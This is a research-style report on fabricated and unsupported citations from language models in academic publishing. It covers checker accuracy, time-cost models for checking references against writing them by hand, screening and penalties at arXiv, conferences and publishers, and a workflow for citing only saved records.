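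Scores are lower on less artificial tests. The best-scoring version of SemanticCite chose the correct verdict from four options for 66% of about 112 citations, but GPT-4.1, not people, had decided which verdicts were correct. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) combines the text with the network of citations between papers. On citations labelled by people, its method rated a wrong citation as more likely to be wrong than a right one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

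*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations. Researchers created most of the wrong citations by distorting correct sentences. The models received the relevant passage and only had to judge the citation against it. They detected changed numbers and names more easily than errors of meaning, such as extending a finding about Twitter to all social media. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by 13.0 points out of 100 for naming the type of error, but by only 1.4 points for deciding whether there was one.

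A cheaper model may be good enough to judge whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources and found no statistically clear difference in how well they judged factual support. However, six models voted on the reference labels before a person reviewed them, so mistakes common to all six may have survived.

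### How far human judges agree

People also disagree about support, which limits how accurate any checker can appear. Studies usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the seven medical studies that reported it, kappa averaged 0.73. If two judges each reject 17% of citations, they would agree by chance 72% of the time, so a kappa of 0.73 means that they agree on 92%. Even then, each judge would accept more than a fifth of the citations that the other rejects.

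The table adds results from two 2026 papers. In *Verifiable by Construction*, annotators compared clinical claims with exact quotes from sources. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 15 researchers checked claims in long AI-written answers. The table also includes *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the preprint of the SourceCheckup study.

| Study | Judgement | Humans with each other | Checker with humans |
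|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Three levels of support, quote supplied | 91% | 89% and 91% |
| *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* | Whether the source supports a medical claim | Not given here | 88% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Six labels for errors in reports | Kappa 0.71 | 76% (kappa 0.62) |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Whether a claim has full support | Not given here | 69% |
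| *GANDR* | Four verdicts on legal claims | 88.5% (kappa 0.85) | 45.8% (kappa 0.28) |

Automated checkers come close to human agreement when someone has already found the relevant passage and the choice is simple, but they do much worse when they must choose among several kinds of failure. In *GANDR*, the checker and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked support but chose different labels for the problem.

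Studies also differ on whether models are too lenient or too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 85% of the disagreements were claims that the model rated as fully supported and the researchers did not. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the model was stricter than the annotator in every disagreement. A journal would therefore need to test its own checker against human judgements before deciding whether its staff should mainly review the claims the checker flags or the ones it accepts.

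Automation suits support checks better than existence checks in one respect. More of its flags are correct, because unsupported citations are much more common than fabricated ones. Suppose a checker detects 85% of bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 17% of citations are unsupported, 64% of its flags will be correct. If it were checking for fabricated references and 0.5% were fabricated, only 4% would be. But the support checker would miss 15% of the bad citations, and a person would still have to read the source to settle each flag. A checker that shows the passage behind each result shortens that reading, but when it reports that no relevant passage exists, the person may have to search the whole paper.

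## What a human check costs compared with writing the citations by hand

A language model can write 40 references in a minute or two, but the author then has to check them. Checking them by hand usually takes longer than writing them would have if the author has already read the papers, but either method can be faster if the author still has to find the papers.

### Why checking can take longer

An author who cites by hand normally has the paper open, so they already know that it exists and what it says. A reference manager can import the record from the DOI, so each reference takes about a minute.

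Someone checking a model's reference has only the reference, so they have to find the record in a database and compare the title and authors. An author writing the citation by hand does the same lookup. So when the author already knows which paper to cite, having a model write the reference and then checking it by hand saves no work.

The checker also has to look up every entry. Most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references, which look like the real ones, so the checker can infer little about the next thirty entries from finding ten good ones.

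A short search cannot show that a paper doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues describe a reference that listed a 2019 conference paper by Kenny and Keane as *Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR*. Google Scholar and DBLP returned nothing. After a much longer search, the team found the real paper, whose title begins *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. A checker who stopped after two searches might have accused the citing authors of inventing the reference.

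Another reference named a paper on using thermal maps to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip. Google Scholar listed it only as a citation. The team had to check the journal's own records to find that the volume and page numbers didn't fit and that the archive held no such paper. Even then, they acknowledged that the paper might be an internal document that outsiders cannot see.

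Many manual searches for references find nothing wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* searched by hand for 464 references and confirmed 30 hallucinated ones in its whole audit, so at most about one search in 15 ended in a confirmed hallucination.

Removing a fabricated reference also leaves a sentence without a source. The checker then has to find a paper that supports the existing claim, and if there is none, the sentence has to change too. An author who starts from a paper can avoid this work by writing what the paper supports.

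### The comparison as a formula

The time to check a list of $N$ references and replace the bad ones is

$$T_{\text{check}}=N\,[\,e+f s+r\,(p+q)\,]$$

Here $e$ is the time for one existence check, $f$ is the share of references that the check flags, and $s$ is the extra search time per flag. The author replaces a share $r$ of the references, and each replacement takes time $p$ to find and $q$ to read. Writing $N$ citations by hand takes $Nh$, where $h$ is the time per citation. Checking is faster only if $h$ is greater than $e+fs+r(p+q)$.

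The table applies the formula to 40 references from two sources: a model writing from memory and a search tool that inserts records from a database. The example assumes that all the search tool's references are real.

| Quantity | Model writing from memory | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Existence check ($e$) | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| References flagged ($f$) | 16 (40%) | 4 (10%) |
| Search per flag ($s$) | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
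| References replaced ($r$) | 12 (30%) | None |
| Finding a replacement ($p$) | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reading it ($q$) | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time per reference | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time for the list | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The times are assumptions. The shares are rough values based on the error rates in earlier sections.

An author who has read all 40 papers can cite them by hand in about 40 minutes, which is faster than checking either list. An author who needs 20 minutes to find, read and cite each paper would take over 13 hours, which is longer than checking either list, but would have read all 40 papers. An author who only checked that the references exist would have read 12 papers with the first list and none with the second.

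For a fairer comparison, suppose both authors read everything they cite. Suppose also that 7 of the 28 real papers in the model's list from memory, and 6 of the 40 from its search tool, turn out not to support the sentences that cite them. For each of these, the author using the model has read a paper for nothing and has to find another.

| Step | Model writing from memory | Search tool | By hand |
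|---|---|---|---|
| Existence checks | 80 minutes | 80 minutes | None |
| Searching for flagged references | 160 minutes | 40 minutes | None |
| Reading the listed papers | 280 minutes | 400 minutes | None |
| Finding other papers | 190 minutes | 60 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Reading those papers | 190 minutes | 60 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Copying records | None | None | 40 minutes |
| Total | 15 hours | 10 hours 40 minutes | 14 hours |

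The list from memory now takes an hour longer than working by hand, while the search tool saves more than three hours. The ten minutes for finding a paper include skimming and discarding unsuitable ones.

To find where the answer changes, let $u$ be the share of references that the author replaces for any reason, $w$ the share that the author reads and then rejects, and $c$ the time to copy a record. The model's list is faster if

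$$p+q+c>e+fs+up+(1+w)\,q$$

Both authors read a full set of papers, so one $q$ cancels from each side:

$$(1-u)\,p+c>e+fs+wq$$

The left side is the time the author saves because the model finds usable papers and does the copying. The right side is the time spent on existence checks, flags and wasted reading. With the assumptions above, the list from memory is faster only if finding a paper by hand takes more than about 13 minutes. For the search tool, the threshold is about 4 minutes.

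The search time per flag is the least certain assumption. If it were 30 minutes instead of 10, the list from memory would take over 20 hours. The list from the search tool would take 12 hours, which is still less than working by hand.

### Time logs from three review articles

In 2023, researchers at Indiana University timed three ways of writing a review article (Kacena, Plotkin and Fehrenbacher, 2024, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Scientific Review Articles*). On each of three topics in bone research, one author wrote a review without AI. A second had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, choose the references and write the draft. A third gave ChatGPT the outline and references from the first author's review. Everyone logged their hours in a timer app.

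*Using AI to Write a Review Article* (Nazzal, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports that a review on nerves and fracture healing took 118 hours with ChatGPT's own references and 168 hours by hand. *Use of AI Language Engine ChatGPT 4.0 to Write a Scientific Review* (Margetts, Karnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 36 hours with ChatGPT's own references and 78 by hand for a review on Alzheimer's disease and bone. But for a review on COVID-19, Awosanya, Harris and colleagues (2024) spent 219 hours on the ChatGPT version with supplied references and 115 on the one by hand, as they report in *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article*. They abandoned the version with ChatGPT's own references because most papers on the subject were too recent to be in the model's training data.

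Dividing the logged hours by the number of references gives a rough time per reference:

| Topic | Finding and reading papers by hand | Fact-checking ChatGPT's own references | Share of those that were wrong | Fact-checking with supplied references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture healing | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 78% | 3 minutes |
| Alzheimer's disease | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 44% | 6 minutes |
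| COVID-19 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 71% | 7 minutes |

On one topic, checking one of ChatGPT's own references took twice as long as finding and reading a paper by hand. It took the same time on another topic and half as long on the third. The comparison is approximate because the fact-checking time covers the text as well as the references, and the time per paper found by hand is based on the number of citations in the draft with supplied references.

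The checking times also leave out most of the work of replacing references. In the fracture review, the author removed 43 of ChatGPT's 55 references and added 134 others while editing. Of the 146 references in the final list, 12 came from ChatGPT. So people still did most of the literature search, but this work was logged as editing.

Six of the 43 removed references did not exist. The other 37 were real papers that did not match the sentences citing them, so checking only whether each reference existed would have missed them.

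Checking was much quicker when people had chosen the references, though they had first spent 14 to 45 hours on the literature. Between 9% and 20% of the citations in these drafts were still faulty, either because the source did not match the sentence or because ChatGPT had copied the source's wording.

The totals are only a rough guide to how long checking takes, because each comes from a single article and the writers had different levels of experience. A senior postdoctoral researcher wrote the COVID-19 review by hand, while a medical student with one earlier first-author paper produced the AI-assisted one. Editing took about 70% of the extra 104 hours, and fact-checking took only 11. A faculty member who knew the subject wrote the fastest of the three Alzheimer's disease versions, while medical students drafted the other two. The model was a 2023 version with no knowledge of papers after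 September 2021. Current models make fewer errors, so checking their references should take less time.

### Sixteen people and 2,530 flags

The largest body of evidence on how much work checking takes comes from Xu and colleagues' audit of published papers. Their program's title test flagged 2,530 of the 2,199,409 references in 56,381 papers. Sixteen trained research assistants then spent about a month checking each flagged reference at least twice. More than half were valid, and 739 were invalid. Two researchers reviewed the invalid ones again.

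The paper does not report hours, but the number of people sets an upper limit. If all 16 assistants had worked full time, at about 160 hours a month each, the time per flag would be

$$\frac{16\times160}{2{,}530}\approx 1\text{ hour}$$

Each flag was checked at least twice, so one check took at most half an hour, and possibly much less. If the assistants spent one day a week on the audit, each flag took about 12 minutes.

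At the upper limit, finding each invalid reference took about three and a half hours of work, because 71% of the flags did not lead to an invalid reference. Spread over all 2.2 million references, that work averages about four seconds each, or less than three minutes per paper. The audit therefore supports both sides of the argument, since a doubtful reference can take a long time to settle, but the program left very few for people to examine in published papers.

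The same title test rejected about half of the references that models wrote for Xu and colleagues, so it would flag about 20 in a list of 40 that a model has just written. Even at 12 minutes each, checking those 20 would take four hours.

Sakai and colleagues also used a program to narrow the search, because they considered it impractical to check all 741,656 extracted references by hand. At two minutes each, that would have taken one person almost 25,000 hours, or about 12 years. The program picked out 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. To save more time, the team stopped checking a paper after confirming one hallucinated reference. It still had to examine ten papers for each one that contained a hallucinated reference.

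### Librarians and other people who bear the cost

Some of this work falls on people who never used the model. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email now come from ChatGPT. Some cite books and articles that do not exist, and others cite invented archival documents.

Sarah Falls, who oversees the library's services to researchers, said it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A published article should appear in a journal's table of contents and usually in several databases, but a letter in an archive may not be catalogued at all, so a failed search proves little. The library plans to ask researchers to check their sources and disclose which ones came from AI, and it will probably limit the time its staff spend on verification.

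Librarians elsewhere describe the same problem. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) reports a growing number of such requests in that state. A columnist for Information Today had expected such requests to decline as the problem became better known, but they kept coming. Futurism quotes someone who spent part of a morning looking up a student's citations. These accounts show that the burden is common, but they can't be used to estimate its size because none gives the time a typical request takes.

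Readers of published papers do some of this checking too. Retraction Watch describes a hospital librarian, Waite, who found a "preposterous number" of nonexistent references in an article in a Springer journal. The article's author then supplied a second list, which contained more nonexistent sources, and a third with real ones, so anyone following the case had three lists to check instead of one.

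Checking whether sources support the claims that cite them can take up much of an organisation's staff time. Wiki Education runs programmes for new Wikipedia editors, and its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes a search for AI-written text in their articles. About half of the organisation's staff spent a month in 2025 reviewing 178 flagged articles. In more than two-thirds, they found claims that were missing from the cited source. They moved some articles back to drafts, cut others to a few lines and proposed some for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors disagreed with several of the deletion proposals and removed them.

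### A check that missed a false reference

Checking every reference can still leave a fake one in the list. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told the journalist 林 that he had used an AI chat tool to polish a journal commentary. Topaz knew that such tools invent references, so he checked all the citations. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned one of them. The tool had inserted a reference to a nonexistent paper, and his check had not caught it.

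The reference had passed several layers of review before the editor noticed it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. "I was mortified," said Topaz, who has studied AI for 15 years. The experience led him to start the audit.

Neither account makes clear whether the tool added the reference before or after Topaz checked the list. If the tool added it before, an expert missed a fabricated reference. If the tool added it after, his check may have been sound but out of date when he submitted the paper. An author who keeps editing with such a tool has to check again after each round. Checking 40 references at two minutes each adds 80 minutes a round, although comparing the new list with the last checked one would be much quicker.

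### The case that checking is cheap

Software can do the first lookups in seconds. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) reports that its tool screened 100 conference papers in about 12 minutes, and RefChecker costs about four cents per paper. In Janse van Rensburg's *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025), an AI agent audited the 916 references in a doctoral thesis in 90 minutes, or about six seconds each.

Janse van Rensburg compares this with months of manual work but did not time that work. At two minutes each, looking up 916 references by hand would take about 31 hours, or four working days. The work would plausibly take months only if the person also read the sources.

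The agent's running time also excludes the manual checking that follows. On 24 published papers with 1,212 references, the agent verified an average of 91.7%, which leaves about 100 unverified. The problems that Janse van Rensburg lists account for at most 30 of these. Checking the other 70 or so by hand, at ten minutes each, would take almost 12 hours. Janse van Rensburg reports a false-alarm rate below 0.5%, but this apparently doesn't count references that the agent failed to verify.

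Checking flagged references by hand takes most of the time, even when there are few of them. The 100 papers that HalluCiteChecker screened probably contain about 4,000 references. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, a person would need more than six hours to clear the 40 false alarms, over 30 times as long as the program ran.

If 2% of references are fabricated, the best independent tools tested by Kim and colleagues would be right about once in every 6 to 10 flags. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need 60 to 100 minutes to find one fabricated reference, or almost six hours with the models that flag most readily. Some small models that are inexpensive to run flagged more than 95% of all references, which leaves a person to check nearly the whole list.

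In the 40-reference example, a program that did the first lookups without adding flags would save the author 80 minutes. The list from memory would then take 13 hours and 40 minutes, slightly less than working by hand. But if the program wrongly flagged half of the 28 real references, the number of flags would rise from 16 to 26, and the extra searches would take 100 minutes, more than the program had saved.

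Machine support checks are fast too. *RefVerifier* reports a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, and its verdicts matched people's in 71% of cases. At that rate, a person would disagree with about 12 of 40 verdicts, but would have to read the sources to find out which ones.

Knowing the field also makes checking faster. Margetts and colleagues suggest that experienced authors recognise inaccurate references more easily than students do. Sakai and colleagues consider it nearly impossible for reviewers to spot hallucinated references outside their own field in the time they have.

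### When each method takes less time

Whether checking costs more than citing by hand depends on the author's knowledge and on how the tool produces its references, so the evidence does not support a general claim either way. The limits in the table come from the 40-reference example and would change with its assumptions.

| Situation | Faster method |
|---|---|
| The author has already read the papers | By hand |
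| The author must find the papers, and the model writes from memory | By hand, unless finding each paper takes more than about 13 minutes |
| The author must find the papers, and the tool inserts database records | The tool's list, unless finding each paper takes less than about 4 minutes |
| The author checks only that the papers exist | Often the model's list, but the author does not learn whether the papers support the text |

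A journal editor can check a submitted reference list or publish it unchecked, but cannot write it by hand. Software that raises few false alarms can make checking practical. In Xu and colleagues' audit, it kept human time to an average of less than three minutes per paper.

Expert authors can check a model's list of citations quickly, but they can also find the right papers quickly without it, so they have less to gain. Newcomers could save more time on finding papers, but they check the list more slowly and are more likely to accept a plausible false reference. Newcomers therefore benefit most from a tool that inserts real records, because the remaining work is mainly reading the papers, which they would need to do anyway.

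## Who checks, and at what stage

A manuscript goes from its authors to reviewers and a publisher, often through a preprint server, and then to readers. The authors are the only people expected to have read the cited papers already. Everyone after them has to look up each reference to check it, and can easily assume someone else already has.

### Authors

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about how they check references, recruiting them through social media and by emailing 300 randomly chosen authors and committee members from eight AI and security conferences. After discarding three contradictory responses, they had 94. Of the 86 people who answered a question about AI, 75 used it for research, and 65 of those 75 (86.7%) said they always verify references from an AI tool. But 39 of all 94 respondents (41.5%) said they copy BibTeX entries, the labelled records that LaTeX users keep,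 without checking them. Thirteen of the 75 AI users (17.3%) said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them.

The team sees a gap between what researchers claim and what they do. All but 29 respondents said they verify every AI reference, so at least 10 of the 39 who copy entries unchecked made that claim. They may not be contradicting themselves, because a person could check a chatbot's references carefully but trust a database's, and most respondents (72.6%) get their entries from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. Copying database entries unchecked is more likely to let in wrong details, such as the false AugMix title, than invented papers. Both figures are also self-reported, so neither measures what people actually do.

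Of the 94 respondents, 86 held authors responsible, three named reviewers, and two each named publishers and AI developers. Yet 66 strongly supported automatic reference checks in submission systems, and only three opposed them.

### Preprint servers

Volunteer moderators at arXiv decide whether a submission is suitable for the archive, but checking its references is not part of their job. Zhao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators therefore stop some hallucinated references when they reject weak papers for other reasons, but the team estimates that 78.8% still get past them.

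Moderators also have less time for each paper than they used to. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Gault, 2026). In October it limited each author to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. It still received 42,000 new papers that month (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026). The cap does little if most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two papers.

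arXiv's main response to unchecked references is a penalty, which Thomas Dietterich, chair of its computer science section, announced in May 2026. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the announcement. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a model's output, they face a one-year ban. Hallucinated references count as evidence, as do a chatbot's comments left in the text. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had penalised authors before but had no standard penalty for misusing AI, and that moderators would consider appeals.

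As Tay describes the announcement, a banned author's later submissions must first be accepted at a peer-reviewed venue. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave a milder account to CERN Courier (2026) in July. He said that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and that only some of them must then submit peer-reviewed work, usually for their next three papers. He also said that arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and that readers can file complaints about any it misses.

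The estimate that 78.8% get through covers papers from before the ban, so it can't show whether the ban works. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

### Reviewers

Of the 30 survey respondents who answered questions about reviewing, 23 (76.7%) said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. The 30 were not a random sample of reviewers, because Xu and colleagues recruited mainly in computer science and people chose whether to respond. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share who don't check thoroughly could be from about 59% to 88%.

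Still, the result is believable, because looking up 40 references by hand would add more than an hour to a review. Of the 94 respondents, 70 rated peer review "not very effective" or "ineffective" at catching errors in reference details.

Some peer reviewers check references. The programme chairs of ACL 2026 report that reviewers found many nonexistent references and that the conference rejected the submissions containing them. But Sakai and colleagues found hallucinated references in more than 100 papers that had passed review at EMNLP 2025.

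Zhao and colleagues measured how often false references remain after the journal process. They checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations were still there. This may be somewhat high, since some unmatched references are real works that the databases lack, and authors have no reason to remove those.

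The estimate also leaves out every preprint that journals turned down. Screening software flags far more problem citations in submissions than in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop many of them. The estimate and the screening results can both be true if journals reject the worst manuscripts but rarely correct the reference lists of the ones they accept. An author can send a rejected manuscript to another journal with the same references.

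### Publishers and conferences

Publishers and conferences can run software on every submission, which no reviewer can do for a whole field. Several now do. Naddaf and Quill report that IOP Publishing screens submissions to all the journals it owns with Grounded AI's tool. Frontiers built its own, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though not all of these turn out to be real problems. Wiley's publishing platform also screens references automatically, according to Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*

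Many journals already have plagiarism software, and Alison Johnston, the editor who rejected a quarter of one month's submissions, uses it to look for fabricated references. The software compares a manuscript's references with published bibliographies, and Johnston checks partial matches by hand. These may be chimeric references, since a real reference normally appears word for word in other papers' lists.

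The penalties vary widely. The table draws on the ACL chairs' statement, ICLR's blog, GPTZero's account of its agreement with EMNLP, and what publishers told Naddaf and Quill.

| Conference or publisher | What happens when it finds a hallucinated reference |
|---|---|
| ACL 2026 | It rejects the paper, even after acceptance |
| EMNLP 2026 | It may reject the paper and bar all its authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences |
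| ICLR 2026 | It rejects the paper and treats the reference as a breach of its code of ethics |
| Springer Nature | It withdraws the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | They reject the paper, or ask for a revision if the conclusions stand and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | It may ask the author to clarify minor issues |

Individual editors can be stricter than their publisher. Johnston's journal, which belongs to Taylor & Francis, does not let authors resubmit a manuscript that contained a hallucinated reference.

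ICLR also requires authors to disclose any use of a language model. The 2026 guidelines for NeurIPS's datasets track make authors responsible for their references, including verifying the citations. *Peer-review Ethics*, from ICML, another large machine learning conference, is more general. It forbids "knowingly inaccurate statements", which would not cover a false reference that the author never noticed. It also requires authors who discover a significant error before publication to tell the chairs and then correct or retract the paper, so an author who finds a false reference at that stage has to judge whether it is significant.

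The conferences that screen submissions rely on people to confirm what the software flags. For ICLR 2026, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 of them in about 1,000 manuscripts. The chairs rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but would not tell Naddaf and Quill how many they rejected. At ten minutes each, checking the 9,000 flagged citations would take 1,500 hours.

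People have to confirm the flags because a small error rate adds up over a long list. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of real references, and its errors are independent, about a third of papers with 40 real references will have at least one flag. A conference that rejected every flagged paper without human review would wrongly reject all of these.

### At submission or after acceptance

ACL 2026 checked citations after it had accepted papers. Its chairs ran an automated checker on the final versions, had senior committee members confirm each flag, and rejected more than 100 papers for citing work that does not exist. By then, some authors had probably already booked travel. The chairs explain that they could use the automated checker at that stage because the papers no longer had to stay anonymous. The association's executive later decided that the rejected papers must go through the normal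 resubmission process, so authors could fix the references but had to face review again.

Checking late means checking fewer papers, but by then reviewers have spent time on papers that the conference will reject. For a rough comparison, suppose a conference accepts a quarter of its 10,000 submissions, which have 40 references each and get three four-hour reviews. Suppose also that its checker flags 1% of references, a person needs ten minutes to settle each flag, and 3% of papers contain a fabricated reference.

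| | Check at submission | Check after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| References to screen | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Flags to settle | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Time settling flags | 667 hours | 167 hours |
| Papers rejected for a fabricated reference | 300 | 75 |
| Time reviewing papers with a fabricated reference | None | 3,600 hours |

The early check takes 500 more hours than the late check but saves 3,600 hours of reviewing. This advantage disappears if the checker flags more than about 7% of references. All five tools that Badalova and Mayr tested wrongly flagged over a quarter of the good references, so the late check could take less total time if the checker is poor or the references are badly extracted.

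The comparison also assumes that a fabricated reference means rejection. If authors could correct it instead, the reviews would not go to waste, and checking only the accepted papers would take less time. A conference's penalty therefore affects when it should check.

An early check can't cover references that authors add when they revise after review. A short second check of only the references that changed in the final version would cover them.

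### After publication

Once a paper is published, correction depends on someone noticing the problem, reporting it and persuading the journal to act. The *Lancet* audit found that 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers had not been corrected, so only about 45 had. Many of the papers were recent, and their editors may not have known about the problem before the audit.

Readers who find a suspicious reference in a published paper often don't report it. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 40 of 90 respondents said they would check it privately or ignore it. A few people report far more than most. According to Naddaf and Quill, the neuroscientist Michał Wójcik has reported more than 500 papers with faulty or mismatched DOIs on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers.

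A report can lead to a quick correction. Guillaume Cabanac reported the garbled reference to his preprint on PubPeer in January 2026, and the dental journal corrected the paper in March. Brett Duane, one of the paper's authors, said that the team had "independently reviewed and verified" all the references that ChatGPT helped to find, but the corrupted one still got through. He said that it did not affect the conclusions.

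Journals and publishers have retracted works with many false references. Tay describes a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. Springer Nature also retracted an article in which 12 of the 14 references reportedly did not exist. Grove reports that the British Educational Research Association's journals removed 19 papers with suspected AI-generated references in May 2026.

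More than half of the references were bad in both Springer Nature cases, while the dental paper had one bad reference. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's director of research integrity, told Naddaf and Quill that the publisher corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. More often, Graf said, false references come with broader problems in the content.

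NeurIPS faced the same question for a whole conference after an outside analysis found hallucinated references in at least 53 accepted papers from 2025. Its board replied that the use of language models was changing rapidly and it was monitoring developments. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sardonic post on a statistics blog, takes the reply as a sign that the board did not know whether to correct such papers, retract them or leave them alone.

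### The dispute over penalties

People who disagree about penalties mostly disagree about what one false reference implies about the rest of a paper. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, told Grove that a false reference deserves only "a speeding ticket". Miller argues that mistakes happen when many co-authors pass a draft around, and that citing a real paper for something it doesn't say does more harm. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis quotes a colleague who goes further and compares hallucinated references to typos because they leave a paper's conclusions unchanged. Spinellis takes the remark as a sign that many citations are perfunctory anyway.

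David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who works on research integrity, replies that checking references is now easy, so authors who skip it can't be trusted to have checked their data. Sanders would retract such papers even if the error was unintentional and the main conclusions still held. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who has reported suspect papers in education journals, considers a one-year ban lenient. Vainker thinks false references often reveal that a model wrote much of the paper, which is otherwise hard to prove.

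Manuscripts that arXiv rejected had a higher rate of hallucinated citations, which suggests that false references go along with other faults. But most affected papers have only one or two, and most of the hallucinated citations submitted to arXiv were in papers that its moderators found acceptable. A long list of invented sources is therefore good grounds for distrusting a paper, but a single one is much weaker evidence.

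A single false reference is poor evidence that the authors used a model carelessly. The nonexistent paper attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva was cited before ChatGPT existed, and an author can still copy it from another paper's reference list. arXiv's ban is for leaving a model's output unchecked, whereas this author has failed to check a source. A leftover chatbot comment is much closer to "incontrovertible" evidence of the offence. The ACL chairs avoided this problem by rejecting papers with nonexistent references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated".

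Newer models make hallucinated citations harder to tell apart from ordinary citation errors, because more of their mistakes are wrong details attached to real papers. Databases and reference managers produce the same kind of error, so a conference that punishes every mismatch will punish authors for faults in the records they copied.

The penalties also fall unevenly. Zhao and colleagues found that 32.1% of last authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated citations had published nothing before 2023. On SSRN, the share was 51.0%. A ban followed by a requirement to publish in peer-reviewed venues is harder on these people than on established researchers, who have other ways to make their work known. arXiv also usually holds all co-authors responsible, so one person's careless reference can get several colleagues banned for a year. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that for a collaboration of thousands,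 arXiv would leave the main penalty to the collaboration rather than suspend everyone. That exception is sensible, but it isn't available to a team of four.

Miller's complaint that authors' time is too valuable to spend checking every citation is less convincing. Software can do the lookups, and authors can resolve a flagged citation faster than anyone else because they should know the paper. If they don't check, an editor or a reader has to do it with less information.

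Harsh penalties deter people largely when they expect to be caught, and Vainker doubts that many authors do. No before-and-after measurement yet shows what arXiv's ban has achieved. Routine screening at submission might deter authors as effectively as a ban, because those who know that software will check every reference have a reason to run it themselves first.

A fixed penalty also applies regardless of what the references are for. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, propose calling nonexistent references misconduct when they serve as data, as they do in a literature review or a study of citation patterns. Naddaf and Quill explain that inventing a source in such a paper amounts to inventing data. An isolated nonexistent reference in an introduction would need a public correction but would not count as misconduct. This proposal fits the evidence better than a fixed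 penalty, although someone has to judge each case.

Penalties for retraction could leave more false references in print. India's main research funder will soon require applicants to declare their retractions, and the country's university rankings will mark down institutions that have many. Achal Agrawal, who campaigned for the funder's rule, accepts that such measures are sometimes unfair but considers them necessary while institutions reward quantity. Sholto David, known for finding manipulated images in cancer papers, told Grove that the penalties could discourage universities from retracting their own bad research. Similarly, authors who report a false reference in their own published paper may fare worse than if they had kept quiet.

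## Writing so that references need less checking

Authors can avoid most fabricated references, and any penalty for them, by never letting a language model write a reference. The model can still suggest search terms, draft the text and mark where a citation belongs. The author then adds each reference from a record they saved after opening the paper.

| Step | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
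|---|---|---|
| 1. Search a database for papers | Papers that the model invented | Irrelevant or weak papers, and Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations |
| 2. Open each paper and note the passage to cite | Nonexistent papers, and real ones that lack the claim | Misreadings |
| 3. Save the record from its source, using the identifier | Invented authors, page numbers and DOIs | Mistakes in the source's own record |
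| 4. Have the model cite only saved records, by key | References that the author never saved | A real source attached to the wrong sentence |
| 5. Have software print the reference list | Details that change in copying | Any mistake already in the saved records |

Many authors cite papers without reading them. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it, while the rest probably copy the reference from another paper. An author who opens the paper doesn't need to check separately that it exists. Noting the relevant passage also makes it quicker to check later whether the drafted sentence matches the source.

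### Saving the record

The third step requires a lookup, which a language model may not perform even when it has the identifier. In September 2025, PNAS published a commentary on immune structures in the ageing brain, and retracted it on 6 July 2026. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes the journal's notice. The editors had noticed citations they could not verify, and the authors acknowledged using Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into formatted references without checking the results. Most of the dozen or so references did not appear in public databases. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, which the journal forbids, so the references were not the only reason for the retraction.

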